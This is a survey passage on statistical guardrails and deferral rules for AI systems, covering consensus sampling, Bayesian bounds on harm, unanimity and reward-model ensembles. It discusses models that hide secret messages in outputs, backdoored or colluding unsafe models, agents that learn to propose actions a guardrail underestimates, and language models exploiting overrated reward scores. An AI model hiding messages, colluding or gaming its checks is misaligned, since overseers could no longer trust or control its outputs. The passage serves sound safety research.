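MIRI's 2017 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* takes a different approach to a doubtful prior. It criticizes KWIK learning for assuming that the true model is in the hypothesis set, because the real universe is too large for any learner to represent. It then describes what it calls a Bayesian view of detecting ambiguity, in which a system with a prior Q over possible labelling rules should do almost as well, on average over the unknown true prior P, as if it had known P from the start.

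This is impossible if Q can be wrong in any way at all, so the talk adds a "grain of truth" assumption. For every rule f and some fixed number G,

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/G.

Q may then underweight a rule by a factor of at most G. If P puts all its weight on one rule, the assumption reduces to w* being at least 1/G, so ordinary realizability is a special case.

The assumption limits how much a bad prior can raise the error rate under a posterior threshold. Suppose the system faces a single decision, the situations do not depend on the true rule, and the system acts only when dissent is at most δ. It then errs with probability at most δ if the truth is drawn from Q, and at most Gδ if the truth is drawn from P. With G = 100, a designer who wants at most a 1% risk under P should set δ to 0.01%. The designer still has to guess G, which is no easier than guessing w*.

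MIRI described the results at that point as preliminary. The results suggested that a system could do fairly well and avoid catastrophic behavior in at least some settings, such as learning from labels that arrive one at a time.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, do without prior weights. They assume that at least s out of k models are safe, without knowing which. Their main concern is harm that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. The method only needs to draw samples from each model and to calculate how probable each model considers a given output. The designer also chooses a number of rounds, R:

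1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k, and return y with a probability equal to this ratio.
4. If y is rejected, start another round. After R rejections, abstain.

When s = 2 and three models give an output probabilities of 0.018, 0.020 and 0.022, the ratio is 0.019/0.020, so the algorithm accepts the output 95% of the time. If the third model gives it a probability of 0.9 instead, the ratio falls to 6%. The algorithm therefore seldom accepts an output that only one model is likely to produce.

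Changing s moves the method between the two kinds of criterion. With s = k, it never abstains and returns a random output from a random model, which is equivalent to an equally weighted average. With s = 1, it uses the lowest probability, so any one model can block an output. If the models are deterministic, an action can get through only if at least k − s + 1 of them output it. At most k − s models are unsafe, so at least one of the models that output the action must be safe.

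#### The risk bound and the abstention rate

In any round, the probability of returning y is the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to y, because the average of all k cancels out. This can't exceed the average over the s safe models, regardless of the other models' probabilities. Over R rounds, the risk of an unsafe output is therefore at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If that average is one in a billion and R is 100, the risk is at most one in ten million. The bound holds for every definition of "unsafe", so no one has to specify one.

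The bound does depend on s. If a designer sets s = 2 but only one of three models is safe, the average includes an unsafe model and may be as high as 50%. Copies matter here too, because a flaw that several models share makes each of them unsafe. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training), because some jailbreaks work on many models at once.

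The algorithm abstains with probability exactly (1 − Z)ᴿ, where R is the number of rounds and Z is the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the s smallest probabilities. If most of the models are safe, Z is at least the overlap of the safe models divided by s. The overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output. With three models, s = 2 and an overlap of 0.2, the algorithm abstains at most 35% of the time with ten rounds and 0.5% with 50. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method improves on this trade-off between abstention and worst-case risk.

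#### Experiments with hidden messages

In the first experiment, two safe sources produced strings of 64 bits, one uniformly at random and the other with a slight bias towards ones. An unsafe source hid a secret of 1 to 16 bits in each string. Consensus sampling suppressed longer secrets more strongly. A safe source produces a one-bit secret by accident half the time, so there is little to suppress.

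The second experiment used an image generator, Janus-Pro-7B, and 30 prompts. Two sources were ordinary runs of the generator, and the third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in each picture. Consensus sampling never returned an unsafe picture, whereas picking a source at random would return one a third of the time.

| Rounds, R | Abstention in the experiment | Abstention expected from (1 − Z)ᴿ |
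|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 6.3% |

The expected figures follow from Z = 1/2, since the two ordinary sources are the same model and the third assigns their pictures probability zero. The results are consistent with these figures, but with only 30 prompts they are also consistent with a true rate of unsafe pictures of up to 12%. The test was easy because identical safe models overlap completely and the unsafe source assigned probability one to its own picture.

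#### The need for overlap

Independently trained models may have almost no overlap on long outputs, even if all of them are safe. If two safe models each put a tenth of their probability at every word on words the other never uses, and otherwise agree, their overlap on a 100-word answer is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. With a third model that has no overlap with either, it would take about 75,000 rounds to bring abstention down to 37%, and the risk bound would be multiplied by the same factor.

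Overlap is less of a problem for yes-or-no decisions and other short, tightly specified answers. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest having large models give short hints to a small, trusted model that writes the answer, or training the large models to stay close to the small one. A designer could also raise the acceptance ratio by a factor of 2ᴸ, capped at 1, but this would raise the risk bound by the same factor.

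#### Reliable Consensus Sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) changes the last step so that the algorithm never abstains. Its version, Reliable Consensus Sampling, keeps the rejected outputs. After R rejections, it shortlists up to s of them with the highest acceptance ratios. For each shortlisted output, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models assign to it, then returns the output with the highest total.

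The risk bound gains a term, (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ, where ρ is the probability that this final step returns something unsafe. The paper treats the term as negligible for large R, but that is true only if the models overlap enough for abstention to be rare. In the paper's tests, which used simulated unsafe models and counted which kind of model produced each response, the original algorithm abstained most of the time.

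| Setting and method | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | No response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority, original | 20.39% | 7.82% | 71.79% |
| Unsafe minority, Reliable | 82.88% | 17.12% | 0% |
| Colluding unsafe models, original | 1.45% | 15.60% | 82.95% |
| Colluding unsafe models, Reliable | 67.90% | 32.10% | 0% |

The paper presents the higher figures in the first column as a gain in safety, but its measure counts an abstention as a failure. Responses from unsafe models more than doubled in both settings. Among returned responses, the share from safe models rose from 72% to 83% with an unsafe minority, and from 9% to 68% with collusion. The change therefore suits a service that must always answer. If a human is available to take over, the change replaces a safe deferral with a riskier response. The two methods differ only when the original would abstain, so all the extra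 responses from unsafe models come from those cases. These responses make up about 13% of the replaced abstentions with an unsafe minority and 20% with collusion.

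## What have experiments found?

In the experiment that comes closest to comparing the two criteria, weighting by the posterior did about as well as top-set unanimity at moderate settings, while the strictest settings blocked almost every action. But the agent in that experiment had an exactly correct prior, which favors posterior weighting. In an older test on real data, unanimity left 41% of geography questions unanswered but produced no wrong answers to the rest. Results from groups of neural networks are mixed, partly because the networks often make the same mistakes.

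### A committee with one correct member

Bengio and colleagues introduce their experiment by describing a committee of wise people whose theories fit the available data equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. If the committee averages its members' predictions of harm, every member has an equal vote, and the correct member can be outvoted.

Suppose ten equally weighted models predict whether an action will cause harm. The correct model gives a 90% chance of harm, and the other nine give 0%. The average is 9%, so a rule that blocks actions with a risk above 10% would allow this one. If the rule used the highest prediction instead, its risk estimate could never be lower than the correct model's. But it would also block a safe action whenever any one model wrongly predicted a risk above 10%.

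In practice, hypotheses are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues use the highest prediction of harm in the top set of hypotheses. As long as the true hypothesis is in that set, this prediction is at least the true probability of harm.

They also derive a rule that needs no α. It multiplies each hypothesis's posterior by the probability of harm that hypothesis predicts, then uses the prediction of the hypothesis with the largest product. Suppose one hypothesis has 90% of the posterior and predicts a 2% chance of harm, while a second has 10% and predicts a 90% chance. The products are 0.018 and 0.09, so the rule uses 90%. If the second hypothesis had only 1% of the posterior, its product would be 0.009 and the rule would use 2%.

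With enough independent observations from a fixed distribution, this rule stops underestimating harm. The true hypothesis eventually has the highest posterior. After that, another hypothesis can have a larger product of posterior and predicted harm only if it predicts more harm than the true one.

### The exploding bandit

The experiment uses a bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. This bandit has ten arms, each with ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's mean reward is the number of those features it has, and each reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

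The agent starts by giving equal probability to each of the 1,024 possible lists. Each reward is evidence about the list, so pulling one arm also gives the agent information about the others.

If a reward exceeds a certain limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. This imitates a conflict between safety and something the user wants, such as profit. In the 2025 version, the limit is the mean reward that the best arm would have on average across random bandits, which works out at about 4.1. With that limit, the risks are:

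| Mean reward of the arm | Chance of explosion per pull | Chance over 25 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 36% |
| 3 | 14% | 97% |
| 4 | 46% | nearly 100% |

Before each pull, a guardrail estimates the risk of every arm and forbids those whose risk is above a cut-off. The agent then picks at random among the remaining arms, favoring those with higher expected rewards. Each episode ends after 25 pulls, or earlier if the guardrail forbids every arm. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and compared four ways of estimating the risk.

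| Source of the risk estimate | Deaths and rewards |
|---|---|
| True list, which a real agent would not know | Almost no deaths at low cut-offs, many at a cut-off of 10% |
| Posterior average | No deaths at low cut-offs, frequent deaths at higher ones; generally less reward than with the true list |
| Top set, α close to 1 | Few arms forbidden and frequent deaths |
| Top set, middling α | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
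| Top set, α close to 0 | Almost every arm forbidden, so few deaths and little reward |
| Largest product of posterior and harm | About as cautious as the top set with a low α |

A 10% cut-off was unsafe even with perfect knowledge of the list, because it applies to each pull separately. An agent that took a 10% risk 25 times would have a 93% chance of dying. A designer who wants to limit the risk over a whole episode therefore needs a much lower cut-off for each action.

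Much of the difference between high and low α comes from the start, when all 1,024 lists are tied and the nth list in the ranking has a ratio of 1/n. With α = 0.1, the top set then contains ten lists picked by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule, and the true list has about a 1% chance of being among them. The guarantee is vacuous unless α is below 1/1,024, and it requires α to be below 1/102,400 to hold with 99% probability.

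With α that low, all 1,024 lists start in the top set, including the one under which every feature adds to the reward. Under that list, an arm's mean reward is its number of features, which averages five. With a limit of 4.1 and a cut-off of 10%, only arms with two features or fewer would be allowed. About 57% of episodes would have no such arm and would end before the first pull. The posterior average would allow arms with up to four features, so fewer than 1% of episodes would end this way.

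No human is available in this experiment. When the guardrail forbids every arm, the run ends early, and the agent learns nothing and loses all the remaining rewards. The experiment therefore shows how many actions a strict rule blocks at first, but not how quickly human answers would reduce that number.

The experiment also favors the posterior average, because in each episode the program draws the true list at random with equal probabilities, which are exactly the agent's prior. The posterior average is then the correct probability of harm given what the agent knows. No episode has a badly chosen prior or a true hypothesis with an unusually low prior, the two situations in which posterior weighting is most likely to fail.

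In the 2024 version of the experiment, Bengio and colleagues set the limit at the highest mean reward in each bandit, so the best arm exploded on half its pulls. An α close to 1 then led to early deaths and little reward. In the 2025 version, a higher α added risk but also brought more reward up to a point, and this reversed only at a 10% cut-off. The amount of reward lost to a cautious guardrail therefore depends heavily on where the danger lies relative to the reward.

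#### How often the estimates were too low

Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the highest estimate in the top set was at least as high as the true risk. Here the agent picked arms uniformly at random, with no guardrail and no deaths. The proven minimum for this frequency is 1 − α/w*, and the observed frequency was well above it for larger values of α.

The good overall frequency came from arms with little risk, where an underestimate matters less. For arms with a 50% chance of exploding, a large α usually led to an underestimate. Guardrail tests should therefore measure errors on dangerous actions separately, because an average over all actions can hide them.

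### From exact posteriors to learned ones

Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes these experiments as toy settings where exact Bayesian calculations are possible. A computer can easily update 1,024 probabilities after every reward, but it can't do this for every hypothesis about the real world, so a practical guardrail would need a neural network to estimate the posterior.

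Bengio and colleagues point out that approximating the top set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. Before each action, the guardrail has to search for a plausible hypothesis that predicts a high risk of harm. A learned estimate will also contain errors, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates. Random pulls in a small bandit do not test the estimates against such an agent.

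Overcaution is another open problem, because simple hypotheses can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behavior could limit this overcaution, as in the pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter described in 2020.

Later work has developed the weighted side further. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a gate for AI agents that act on information they stored earlier, which may no longer be correct. The gate lets the agent proceed only if both of these conditions hold:

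1. The expected loss is no greater than a fixed limit or the cost of abstaining.
2. The posterior probability of a loss above the fixed limit is small enough.

Suppose abstaining carries a loss of 1, the fixed limit is also 1, and the second condition allows at most a 0.5% chance of a large loss. If a stored address has a 1% chance of being outdated, and using an outdated one would mean a loss of 50, the expected loss from using it is 0.5. This meets the first condition, but the 1% chance of a large loss fails the second, so the agent abstains. The gate combines the expected-loss rule with a posterior threshold. The agent can also check before deciding, for example by looking up the address again, but the check adds a loss of its own.

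*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) studies a guardrail that withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit, compared with abstaining. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A limit of ln 2 would block any prediction that doubled the odds of harm, whether from one in a million to two in a million or from 1% to about 2%. A limit on the added probability would treat those two increases very differently. The paper's theorems concern the chance that training produces a predictor that exceeds a chosen level of risk despite the guardrail.

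An experiment with a language model provides some evidence about the problem these rules are meant to solve. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned the model to support their argument that a penalty for departing from an ordinary Bayesian predictor is unreliable. They proposed their more cautious alternative only in theory, so the experiment does not show how well that alternative would work.

### Unanimity on real questions

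A decade ago, Khani and colleagues tested unanimity on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about US geography, such as "what river runs through the most states". Their program learned from 600 questions paired with database queries and then had to translate the other 280 into queries.

Their method allows infinitely many consistent dictionaries, so checking every one would have been impractical. They instead picked two at random, in a way that ensures that if the consistent dictionaries don't all translate a question the same way, the probability that these two do is zero. The program therefore translates each question with only these two dictionaries and answers if the translations match.

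In the simplest version of the method, the program can answer a new question whenever its words can be obtained by adding and subtracting the words of earlier questions. For example, "cities in Ohio" minus "cities in Iowa" plus "area of Iowa" gives the words of "area of Ohio". Adding and subtracting the corresponding database terms gives the right query, even though the program never works out which word means what.

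The program recovered the correct database terms for 70% of the test questions. For 84% of those, there was only one way to combine the terms into a query that matched a pattern from training. The program therefore gave complete answers to 59% of the test questions, and all of those answers were correct.

The best program at the time had 91.1% precision and recall. On 280 questions, that would mean about 255 right answers and 25 wrong ones, compared with about 165 right answers, no wrong ones and 115 deferrals under unanimity. Khani and colleagues caution that the figures are not quite comparable because the other programs used more hand-designed features. They suggest using unanimity as a first pass and sending the remaining questions to a human.

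The perfect score does not guarantee error-free answers on this dataset, because the program's assumptions about language were false. For example, "largest" means different things in "largest river" and "largest city". Khani and colleagues dealt with this by treating pairs of neighboring words as units, and removed training examples that did not fit. About 165 correct answers with no errors are still consistent with a true error rate of up to 1.8%.

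They also compared unanimity with a confidence cut-off on artificial data. The cut-off method found the single dictionary that fit the examples best on average. This dictionary could predict fractional counts of each database term, so the method answered only if every count was close enough to a whole number. With a tolerance of 0.1, it would round 0.95 to 1 but decline to answer if any count was 0.6.

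Khani and colleagues then drew many different subsets of the training data and examined those that most favored each method. Unanimity was always 100% precise. On an unfavorable subset, the single dictionary made errors at every tolerance they tried. An adversary who chooses the training questions can therefore make a unanimous system defer more often, but can also make the single-dictionary system give wrong answers. The comparison is only indirect evidence about posterior thresholds, because the tolerance measures closeness to a whole number, which is not a posterior probability.

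When the program requested answers only to questions it could not work out from earlier answers, it needed half as many human-labeled examples to reach the same coverage. When an adversary altered some of the training answers, a version of the method that took the maximum number of alterations as an input stayed 100% precise, although its coverage fell.

### Worst-case and average scores for language models

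Experiments on reward models offer evidence from larger neural networks. A reward model predicts how much people would like a response, and developers use its scores to improve a language model. If they train it too far toward high scores, the language model learns to give responses that the reward model overrates, and the real quality of its responses falls. Researchers call this overoptimization.

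One remedy is to train an ensemble of reward models and combine their scores. Taking the lowest score resembles unanimity, because a response scores well only if every reward model rates it highly. Taking the mean resembles a posterior average with equal weights. Suppose four of five reward models give one response a score of 3 and the fifth gives it −2, while all five give another response 1.5. The first response has the higher mean (2 versus 1.5), but the second has the higher minimum (1.5 versus −2).

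Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared these methods using ensembles of five reward models. They also tried a third method, which subtracts a penalty from the mean when the scores vary. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgment, and in some runs they reversed 25% of its preferences to imitate disagreement between people.

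In one set of tests, the language model wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt, and the ensemble of reward models picked the best using the mean, the minimum or a penalized mean of their scores. With accurate labels, none of the three methods led to overoptimization. With 25% of labels reversed, only the mean did. All three methods did better than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with accurate labels and 75% with noisy ones.

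When Coste and colleagues used the scores to train the language model instead, the minimum and the penalized mean reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it until a small penalty was added for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the quality of the responses.

With noisy labels, optimizing the mean also made the reward models disagree more. The variance of their scores grew during training to about 2.5 times its starting value, but rose by only about 20% when the penalized mean was optimized instead. Optimizing the mean therefore moved the language model towards responses that some of the reward models overrated.

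*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found less benefit from caution. It used reward models with 220 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on human preferences. Taking the minimum of the models' scores did worse overall than the other methods, and taking the mean was usually at or near the top, although the differences were small. More cautious methods did slightly better for the smaller reward models on one summarization task, where the scores probably varied more.

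Coste and colleagues ran their main tests on reward models with only 44 million parameters, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Using the minimum score across reward models helps when one model detects an error that the others miss, but it can hurt when one model wrongly gives a good response a low score, since that score alone can rule the response out.

Neither study tests deferral. The language model always produces a response, so when one response scores low, it chooses another rather than asking a human. It also searches many responses for the highest score, which makes it more likely to find errors in the scores than a system that only handles the cases it meets. The studies can show which way of combining scores is harder to exploit, but not how many questions a human would have to answer or how many harmful actions a deferral rule would prevent.

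### When every model makes the same mistake

Unanimity gives strong protection only if the models tend to err in different cases. Suppose five models are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong in only 1 case in 100,000. If half of each model's errors occur in cases that all five get wrong, that happens in 5% of cases. If the models also give the same wrong answer in those cases, neither unanimity nor any posterior threshold would lead to a deferral.

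Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much the source of the differences between models matters. They trained five networks from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times to produce 25 reward models. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data but often disagreed on new responses, especially if they came from different original networks. Two models from different original networks picked a different best response out of 16 more than half the time.

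Ensembles made from different original networks also worked better. On the summarization task, responses chosen by such an ensemble beat the original language model's responses 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared one original network and 85.3% for a single reward model. A designer who wants agreement to be informative should therefore vary as much of the training process as possible, which is expensive.

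Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors:

- Language models trained to be helpful wrote about half their answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the human preference data had that format.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text when the reward models had learned from people's preferences between summaries.
- Summaries became shorter and left out numbers when the reward models scored factual accuracy.

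In each case, all the reward models favored the change, so their agreement gave no warning. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from their training data. Training can push a language model into that region, where the reward models all make the same extrapolation errors. A deferral system faces a similar risk in unfamiliar situations, which is often when it most needs to ask.

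*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble of reward models converges to the right behavior if the models' errors average out to zero. If the models share a bias, adding more of them does not remove it, and the ensemble converges to the behavior that the biased average rewards.
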